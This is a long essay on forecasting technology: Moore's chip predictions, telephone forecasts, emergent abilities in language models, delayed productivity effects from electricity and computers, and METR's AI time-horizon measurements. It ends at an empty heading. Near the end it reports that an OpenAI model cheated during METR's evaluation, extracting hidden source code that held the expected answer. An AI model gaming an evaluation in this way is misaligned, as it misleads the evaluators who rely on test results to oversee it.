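Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild, made one of the best attempts to predict a technology's uses from a numerical trend. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) starts with the number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. Adding components spreads the cost of the package more widely, but adding too many leaves too many chips faulty. The lowest-cost number was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much, and 65,000 by 1975. He based this projection on only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

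He then asked what cheap electronics would make affordable. He explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* that people at the time thought only the military could pay for chips, and that he wanted to show chips would have more uses than anyone expected.

| Moore's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| An electronic wristwatch, which "needs only a display" | On sale in 1972 |
| Home computers, or at least terminals connected to a central computer | Ready-made home computers on sale in 1977 |
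| Automatic controls for cars | Chips controlled some engines by the late 1970s |
| Personal portable communications equipment | Handheld mobile phones on sale in 1983 |

All of these uses arrived, although Moore gave no dates for them and hedged on the home computer. He was less accurate about the number of components per chip. Moravec puts a typical chip of the mid-1970s at about ten thousand components, though the densest memory chips came much closer to the 65,000 Moore had predicted. In 1975 Moore slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. His predictions about uses still held because none of them required a particular component count by a particular year.

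The method worked because computers, radios and watches already existed and people already wanted them. Moore only had to see that chips would make them smaller and cheaper. He could not have predicted web search or social media this way, since neither had an expensive predecessor. He also didn't discuss what families would do with a computer or how portable phones would change their habits. He thought "the biggest potential" lay in large systems such as telephone exchanges, which looks wrong given the market for phones, although much of what people do on their phones now runs in data centres, which are very large systems.

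### From computing speed to abilities

Moravec tried to match abilities to particular levels of computing power, which he measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He drew mainly on thirty years of experience with computer vision.

| Computing power | What a vision program can do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line |
| 10 MIPS | Track a complex grey patch, as guided bombs do |
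| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Form a rough three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find a three-dimensional object in clutter |

The last level was partly a projection from programs that took an hour to do the job at 10 MIPS. Programs for reading printed text followed a similar course. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and ones that could learn unusual typefaces came after computers reached 100 MIPS.

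Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match a human mind by starting from the retina, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. As a check, he calculated that Deep Blue had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS for chess, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. The check is weak, because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

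He projected that cheap computers would reach 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which cost $1,599 in 2022, can do about 83 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That is a very good forecast for 25 years ahead, although a graphics card is more specialised than the computers he was counting, and ordinary processors are still far slower.

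Moravec also foresaw how companies would use this computing power. He expected supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer to learn from large collections of examples, and the robot's maker to then copy the results into every robot. AI companies now train their models in much this way. But he was wrong to place social interaction among the hardest skills for machines, since they could hold a fluent conversation well before they could tidy a kitchen. He could not have predicted from computing power alone that the internet would supply an enormous amount of text to learn from but very little data on how to handle dishes.

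Anyone who used the general trend in computing to predict AI would have gone wrong much earlier, because what AI could do depended on the computing power available to each program. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but the typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Moravec explains in *Power and Presence* (1998) that funding fell as fast as prices did. Researchers who had used $10 million machines in the 1960s were using $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Once they could not switch to cheaper machines, the power available to each program began to double every year, and programs soon began to read text and recognise speech.

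### What people expected of the telephone

*Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, reviews what people expected of the telephone in its first decades. Elon University's list of forecasts from the book includes a movement out of cities, more flexible work, less business for the post office, less loneliness and world peace. People also expected the telephone to help criminals and the police.

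Some people were good at forecasting technology but bad at forecasting its effects on society. John J. Carty, later chief engineer of the telephone company AT&T, wrote in 1891 that telephones without wires were an interesting possibility. In 1907 he predicted a world telephone system that would require a common language and unite humanity in "one brotherhood". Wireless telephones and a world telephone system now exist, but they have not united humanity.

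Pool credited the better forecasts about the telephone largely to people who combined technical knowledge with attention to costs and customers. In an 1878 letter to investors, Alexander Graham Bell described wires running from homes, shops and factories to a central office, and lines joining the offices of different cities. He compared the network to the pipes that already brought gas and water to houses. By contrast, the prediction that telephones would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not from telephone engineers or the police.

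Even the telephone's promoters misjudged what customers wanted. The sociologist Claude Fischer found that they saw it as a descendant of the telegraph and expected people to use it for similar messages. *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité* (Fischer, 1990) credits customers with overturning this idea against the industry's resistance. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills*, one telephone manager found in 1909 that 30 percent of calls were "idle gossip", averaging seven and a half minutes each. He disapproved, but companies gradually realised they could make more money from chat than from business. By 1911 a Californian firm was advertising its service as a cure for the loneliness of farmers' wives.

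Other people expected the telephone to become a form of broadcasting. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* describes a service in Hungary that began in 1893 and eventually sent news, stock prices, plays and concerts over the telephone to more than six thousand subscribers. People did want entertainment at home, but radio soon provided it better. A forecaster may therefore have to foresee a technology's competitors in order to foresee its effects.

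Critics in the 1920s disagreed about whether the telephone would end the habit of visiting friends or leave nobody in peace. Mid-century studies found that it had apparently not reduced social contact, and in some of them people with telephones wrote more letters than people without. Pool thought such questions were hard to settle even afterwards, writing that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction." Any score for the early forecasts therefore depends partly on judgement.

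### When more becomes different

Some effects are hard to foresee because a large amount of something can behave differently from a small amount. The physicist Philip Anderson made the best-known case for this in "More Is Different", published in Science in 1972. He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but argued that knowing the laws for the parts is not enough to work out how a large number of parts will behave together. One of his main examples was broken symmetry. The laws that govern atoms favour no particular place or direction, yet the atoms in a crystal settle into a lattice with a definite position and orientation. The lattice makes the crystal rigid, a property that no single atom has.

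The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt applied the idea to machine learning in a series of blog posts in 2022. In one of his examples, 10,000 cars can easily cross a highway in 15 minutes, but 20,000 at once might take more than an hour. In another, a chain reaction started by one neutron in a lump of uranium dies out after about 100 neutrons if each produces 0.99 new ones on average, but can grow explosively if each produces 1.01. Steinhardt pointed out that larger neural networks had likewise gained abilities that nobody had designed, such as learning a new task from a few examples in a prompt. He expected future systems to differ in kind from those of 2022, and so to surprise people who only extended existing trends.

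Anderson's broken symmetry depends on particular physical materials, and *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) notes that it does not carry over directly to AI models. Physicists can calculate how much uranium will sustain a chain reaction, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of which ability will appear at which model size. Steinhardt's argument is therefore a good reason to expect surprises if a trend continues, but it doesn't help predict what they will be or whether the trend will continue.

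### Sudden abilities in language models

In the same year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reported apparent cases of this. It called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Its examples included multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026). Models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved rapidly. Other researchers worried that dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly.

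Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the improvement is often smooth and predictable if researchers instead measure the probability a model assigns to the correct answer.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism. The quality of a model's attempts varies, and a test measures only how often it exceeds a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 50, the average quality is 40, and attempts typically vary by 5 points. About 2 percent will pass. If the average then rises by 5 points with each new model, the next four models will pass 16, 50, 84 and 98 percent of the time.

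By November 2026, researchers had found that this explains only some of the reported jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, cites several studies that found sharp changes during a single model's training. These changes appeared in continuous measures and in the model's internal representations, where a pass mark cannot create them. Researchers still don't know which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works.

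For predicting social effects, however, the strict score may be more useful. A bank can't use a payment system that gets nine of the ten digits in an account number right, so whether it adopts one depends on exact answers. The effects of a jump can therefore still be sudden even if the jump is an artefact of scoring. A forecaster could have predicted the jump by watching the smooth measure improve, but only after working out which measure mattered and what level it had to reach for that use.

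### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people who want to prevent a technology's harmful effects face a dilemma. While the technology is new, they can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

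In 1900, when there were few cars, a city could have planned its streets for them at little cost if anyone had known what was coming. By 1969 the country's roads and the land set aside for them covered an area the size of Kentucky, and new freeways often filled up as soon as they opened. Planners understood the problem by then, but millions of people had chosen homes and jobs they could reach only by car.

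The dilemma describes a tendency, and both halves have exceptions. Wells foresaw suburbs when cars were rare, and governments later removed lead from petrol even though nearly every car used leaded fuel. Lead was easier to remove than congestion because refiners could change the fuel without drivers having to move house. Collingridge advised keeping technologies easy to change for as long as possible, so that people could correct mistakes they had not foreseen.

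This advice is hardest to follow for someone who expects the trend to stop early, because keeping other options open costs money now and seems wasteful if the technology will never become important. If they are wrong, the cheapest time to act may already have passed.

### Whether unforeseen effects make people expect a plateau

The US Department of Defense's *Limits Forecasting* lists "failure of nerve" and "failure of imagination", terms from the writer Arthur C. Clarke, as separate causes of bad forecasts. A forecaster with a failure of nerve has the relevant facts but will not draw the conclusion they support, while one with a failure of imagination misses possibilities that nobody has discovered yet. The second failure may help to cause the first, because someone who cannot imagine what a better technology would be for may conclude that it won't get much better.

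A few cases suggest that people sometimes judge future demand for a technology by the uses they can already see. Krugman expected the internet's growth to slow because he thought most people had nothing to say to each other. William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, said in 1878 that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messengers and errand boys.

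But people also expect plateaus for other reasons. The engineers who warned that chip progress would end were worried about physics, and Kasparov knew what would happen if chess machines kept improving. In Harvey and Reimers's experiments, people flattened trends in invented sales figures, which had no social effects to imagine. Expecting a trend to stop may also keep people from imagining its effects, since they have little reason to think about what would happen if it continued. Individual cases cannot separate these explanations. Researchers could test them by asking half the participants in an experiment to list uses for a better version of a technology before forecasting its progress, then checking whether they forecast more progress than the other half.

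The link is most plausible for technologies whose progress depends on customers' money. Moore wrote in 1965 that manufacturers could make almost every chip work if it was worth paying for the engineering. A forecaster who could imagine only military buyers would have expected less investment and therefore slower progress. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts that most technology forecasts are too optimistic, but says the success of computers and wireless telephones surprised even some of their inventors and promoters.

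## Effects that arrive decades after the technology

A technology that has changed society little by the time it stops improving can still change it a great deal afterwards, as airliners did after their speed levelled off. People may still be adopting the technology and rearranging their work to suit it. Suppose a machine cuts costs by 10 percent for any company that uses it, and the companies using it when engineers stop improving it account for 5 percent of all costs. The machine is then saving half a percent of all costs. If its users later account for 80 percent, the same machine will save 8 percent, sixteen times as much.

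James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power's gains came only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to matter much. Engines improved a good deal in those sixty years, so slow adoption does not explain the whole delay.

### From invention to reorganised work

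Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to its social effects into four stages. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A language model | Research, and learning from real use |
| Product | A code editor built on the model | Making it reliable enough for real work |
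| Early adoption | People writing simple apps with AI | Finding out what it is good for |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Changing organisations, laws and habits |

A product can fail even when the method behind it tests well. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in its maker's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

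Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires many people to agree. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows the delay is harmful.

Slow adoption can also hold back the technology itself. AlphaZero needed about three hours of training to play chess better than any human, because it could learn by playing against itself. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers had to put them on real roads to find out what went wrong.

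### Electric motors in factories

Factory electrification became the standard example of a delayed effect after *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared it with the slow payoff from computers. In 1899, twenty years after Edison's light bulb, 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power driving factory machinery. The motors' share took about two more decades to reach half.

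A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows alongside them. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factory owners gradually abandoned this system.

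From the 1880s, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s, some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, so that they could switch off one department without stopping the others. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 percent of the total.

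Giving each machine its own motor brought much larger gains. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. By 1901 manufacturers were reporting 20 to 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. These early adopters may have been unusually well suited to the new system, or unusually keen on it. The system cost more to install, because the separate motors together needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor.

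The next table combines Devine's figures with one from David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 128 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 |

Output per hour rose by 28 percent over the twenty years in which motors came to supply half of factory power, and by 72 percent over the next ten. David and Wright also use total factor productivity, a broader measure that compares output with labour and capital together. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a few isolated inventions cannot explain the acceleration.

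Factory owners waited mainly because their old plants still worked and it didn't pay to scrap them. Many added motors to their existing equipment instead. Electricity from public utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, and the 1920s were a good time to build new factories. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended. Industrial wages, adjusted for inflation, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently.

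David and Wright therefore don't give electricity all the credit. Manufacturing productivity also accelerated in Britain and Japan as factories electrified, but by less. In Britain, its growth rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937, and in Japan it rose from 2.2 to 4.3 percent in the 1920s. One would expect this pattern if electricity was one important cause among several.

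Power was still getting cheaper, so electrification is not a pure case of effects that follow a plateau. But engineers had what they needed for the most valuable change, the new factory layout, nearly two decades before it showed up in national figures.

### Computers and the productivity statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour had grown by nearly 3 percent a year from the late 1940s to 1973. Growth then slowed to about 1.5 percent, just as companies were buying computers in large numbers. Paul David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos, the generators that supplied electric power.

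Economists had several other explanations. Computers were still a small part of the equipment that companies owned, much as steam had once been a small part of the economy. Statisticians also had trouble measuring improvements in services such as banking. And some economists thought computers weren't that useful.

Around 1995, about 24 years after Intel's first microprocessor, productivity growth returned to nearly 3 percent a year. The gain came partly from rapid improvement in computers and chips, and partly from industries that used them, such as retailing. About ten years later, growth fell back to roughly its pre-1995 rate. Krugman writes that the example of electrification had helped economists predict the delayed payoff. The payoff was, however, smaller and shorter than David's comparison might have suggested.

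Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, found a long lag between invention and faster productivity growth for steam, electricity and computing. They also found that the prices of steam engines, electric motors and computing equipment fell rapidly. A technology's price can therefore fall steeply while productivity figures stay flat for a long time. However, all three technologies are famous successes, so they cannot show how often a technology that disappoints at first later raises productivity growth.

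A delayed effect on growth may also be temporary. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while people were still adopting it. Output per hour then stayed at its higher level, but the light bulb no longer added to its growth. The paper leaves open whether generative AI will follow this pattern or keep leading to further inventions, as the dynamo did.

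### The productivity J-curve

Companies that adopt a new technology also spend heavily on retraining staff and redesigning procedures, and national accounts mostly miss the value of this work. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain how the omission makes productivity growth look too low at first and too high later.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who together produce 100 units a year. For three years it assigns ten of them to redesign its work around new software. Then they return to their old jobs, and the company produces 120 units a year.

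| Period | Output in the statistics | Redesign work, not counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Years 1 to 3 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| From year 4 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the workers are producing as much value as before. It then rises by 33 percent from that low. The true gain is 20 percent, and part of that is the return on thirty worker-years of redesign. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs well above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

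Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US total factor productivity was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017, after counting the unmeasured investment that went with computer hardware and software. In a 2018 version of their paper, they put the gap at 11.3 percent for the end of 2004. By these figures, true growth between the two dates was about 0.3 percentage points a year higher than official growth, too little to turn those slow years into a boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that investment in AI was distorting the figures slightly in 2018, and that this effect was growing.

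Nobody can observe this investment directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer its size largely from how far a company's market value exceeds the value of its measured assets. Their estimate will be too high if investors are too optimistic. A dip in productivity also doesn't show that a boom is coming, because a technology that wasted people's time would produce the same dip.

### How long countries take to adopt

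Countries have adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, according to *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which uses data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies and 139 countries and puts the average at 41 years.

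Both studies found that the lags have shortened. Railways and telegrams often took many decades to reach a country, while computers, mobile phones and the internet typically arrived within a few decades and sometimes within one.

These averages include many poor countries, so they overstate the delay in places like the United States. But a technology's arrival in a country doesn't mean that most people there use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the gaps between countries in how much they used a typical technology shrank by about 4 percent a year, a rate that halves a gap in about 17 years. The gaps closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

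Latecomers can adopt a technology quickly, partly because they can copy what others have worked out. Britain built most of its national power grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japanese factories were already more electrified than American ones by 1930. Small Japanese workshops often had no steam engines to replace, so they went straight from hand tools to electric motors. The first companies to use a technology have no one to copy, so shorter lags between countries don't guarantee that pioneers will reorganise any faster.

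### "AI as Normal Technology"

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Researchers can improve a method within months, but developers take longer to build reliable products from it, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. Narayanan said in an interview with Tim O'Reilly that business software would take decades to change, however fast AI's capabilities improved.

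In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor noted a surge of interest in the essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. They cautioned that these new readers might have misunderstood it. The essay's forecast of slow effects did not depend on capabilities leveling off, so a single weak model or breakthrough was no reason to accept or reject it.

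Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but often for routine tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent used a chatbot to help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Doctors who rely on a bad answer also face malpractice suits and professional rules.

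Counting users can make adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Personal computers had reached 20 percent of adults after three years, but they were expensive, and their owners may have used them much more than people use generative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think AI may have spread more slowly than personal computers did.

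The essay is partly a recommendation, since Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep control of AI systems and adopt them carefully in risky settings. If companies and governments put speed first instead, part of the predicted delay will disappear.

### Replies to the essay

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because having access to a tool is different from using it well. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason step by step to ChatGPT, less than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Critics often point out that AI needs no new factories or cables. A company can put a new model on hundreds of millions of phones and laptops in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

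That example also shows that some barriers can disappear quickly. Use of these models rose dramatically once OpenAI had GPT-5 switch to them automatically, so that users didn't have to learn anything or choose a model themselves.

AI may also be able to do part of the work of adoption. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but Newman suggests that a sufficiently capable AI might adapt itself to a job, so that nobody has to reorganise the job around it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles lie outside the technology, so improving its design cannot remove them. They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that weren't holding it up. In legal disputes, for example, both sides may use AI to do more work without improving the outcome.

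Their answer is convincing for air traffic control, where the obstacles are largely institutional. It is weaker for ordinary office work, where much of the delay comes from retraining people, rewriting software and documenting procedures. The same kind of work causes the dip in the J-curve, so if AI did much of it cheaply, the dip would be shallower and shorter.

Newman also suggests that early adopters may take business from slower rivals. A new company can design its work around AI from the start, as builders of new factories in the 1920s could plan for individual motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect liability, regulation and customers' worries about safety to slow such companies too. Competition should therefore matter most in lightly regulated industries that are easy to enter.

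The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, disagrees on a more basic point. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), it predicted that within two to ten years AI would begin to improve itself in a loop and become capable enough to make most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor claim irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even such a system would face obstacles it could not remove by redesigning itself, though they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement.

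oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, disputes the essay's measures of adoption and argues that even a slow transformation can be different in kind from earlier ones. If so, history may be a fair guide to how long AI's effects take and a poor one to what they will be.

### Judging a technology before its effects arrive

If important technologies usually take decades to show their effects, a few years without visible effects are only weak evidence that a new technology is unimportant. Suppose that nine in ten transformative technologies have no visible effect on productivity in their first ten years, and that unimportant ones never have any. Someone who gives a technology a 50 percent chance of being transformative, and sees no effect after ten years, should lower that chance only to 47 percent. If just two in ten transformative technologies still had no visible effect after forty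 years, seeing none by then should lower the chance to 17 percent.

A technology's lack of effect on society is weak evidence that the technology has leveled off. Productivity stayed flat for years while computers improved quickly, so measuring the trend itself is a better way to tell whether it has stopped.

People can look for a technology's effects early in the few places that have already reorganised around it. In 1901, national statistics gave little sign of what electric motors would do, but some factories were already reporting much higher output. Horse breeders likewise cut back long before most farms had given up their horses. If even the organisations that have rebuilt their work around a technology gain nothing from it, we have much better reason to doubt that it will transform the rest.

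## Whether AI progress is levelling off, and which effects have appeared

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. METR has published it since March 2025. By late 2026 neither the time horizon nor the other broad measures showed a plateau, although the leading models had become too capable for METR's test to measure. AI's effects on work and profits were much smaller than its gains in ability.

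### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, and the longest take a working day or more. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. AI models then try the same tasks, and a program scores the results. If h is a model's time horizon and t is the length of a task, METR assumes that

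chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The same curve also gives horizons for higher success rates, and these are much shorter. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of 32 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. If that continued, they wrote, within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

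METR's January 2026 update repeated the exercise with 228 tasks. The doubling time stayed at 196 days for the whole period but fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023. Part of that change came from the choice of tasks. With the new set, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

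METR points out that its tasks differ from ordinary work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and the people who set the times knew no more about the background than a new freelancer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work, and notes that agents do much worse when someone judges their work as a whole. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also criticises the tasks as unrealistic.

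These objections bear more on how capable AI must be before it is useful than on whether its progress is levelling off. If real work is ten times as hard for AI as METR's tasks of the same length, the models need about 3.3 more doublings to reach a given level of usefulness, which takes just under two years at seven months each. That delay is long enough to matter for a business plan, but it isn't evidence that the trend is flattening.

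### An S-curve through the same measurements

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dated 9 February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. METR had earlier fitted the same kind of curve to older data and reported an inflection point far in the future.

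The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair. They fitted their curve to the horizons directly, whereas METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. On the direct scale, the squared error depends almost entirely on the newest models. A 10 percent miss on a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, or 324 when squared, while a 10 percent miss on a four-minute horizon adds only 0.16. METR fitted its curve to be about equally wrong in percentage terms for every model, so it was bound to do worse on this measure. The S-curve also has one more parameter, and both curves were judged on the data used to fit them.

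Their second argument is about causes. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two abilities, roughly

horizon = base ability × (1 + reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from larger models and more data. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. If each ability follows its own S-curve, the product of the two can look exponential for a while, like the successive S-curves described earlier. Their fit put the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. When they tried exponential growth for both abilities instead, the error rose from 204 to 2,875. This comparison is fairer than the first because they fitted both versions in the same way.

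On this account, progress will level off unless there is another advance as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues leave open whether there will be one, and they describe continued exponential growth as plausible. They say they aimed to show how fragile the existing forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

METR has seen no sign of a slowdown and does not fit an S-curve, because of the ceiling problem described earlier.

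### What METR measured next

The simple S-curve implies a ceiling that can be checked against later models, whether or not anyone meant it as a forecast. On METR's older set of tasks, the best models released shortly before and after June 2025 had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling would be about twice that, a little over three hours. The next table gives METR's results on the newer set, starting with the last model that Ge and colleagues used.

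| Model | Date of METR's result | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 3 February 2026 | 3 h 57 min | 41 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 February | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 February | 6 h 30 min | 47 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 April | 5 h 42 min | 54 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 April | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min |
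| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 May | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

The change of tasks raised the estimates for some recent models, but by far too little to explain a rise from three hours to sixteen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. A seven-month doubling time would have brought the best model to about four hours by April 2026. Mythos's horizon was at least four times as long.

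In the spring, three OpenAI models in a row were estimated at about six hours, though the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the models differed. Anthropic's models improved in the same months, so the apparent plateau was limited to OpenAI's releases.

The two-part model has held up longer because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens only afterwards. Time-horizon measurements cannot show whether the two-part model was right, because METR warns that its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, and cheating complicated its next attempt, the June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

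| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Readers could infer a step back from Mythos from the first figure alone, or an enormous leap from the last alone.

### An easy stretch in the curve

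A straight line on METR's chart suggests that each doubling of the horizon is about as hard as the one before. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) checked this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data. They inferred each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, then plotted difficulty against the human time.

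Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to doing thirty-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase and looks the same on the chart, but it takes a much larger gain in ability. Their curve predicted results on tasks not used to fit it, and it did better than METR's on all 12 of the scores they tried, mostly because it was more accurate for models from the GPT-4 era.

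Leading models crossed the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so some of the speed-up that METR has measured since 2023 may come from the tasks rather than the models. The rise from one hour to sixteen hours is outside that stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their own estimates of each system's general ability, rescaled to METR's units, almost matched METR's chart.

They also found that repeated attempts by the same system at the same task had the same outcome 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent expected if attempts were independent. A 50 percent horizon therefore describes a mixture of tasks that a model reliably completes and tasks that it reliably fails, more than an even chance of success on each task.

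Nobody knows how quickly difficulty rises with length for tasks beyond 30 hours. It could rise slowly again, or it could rise steeply, which would look like a plateau on METR's chart even if AI ability kept growing at the same pace. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR stopped adding to the chart after Mythos, so researchers have had to turn to other measures.

### The pace inside Anthropic

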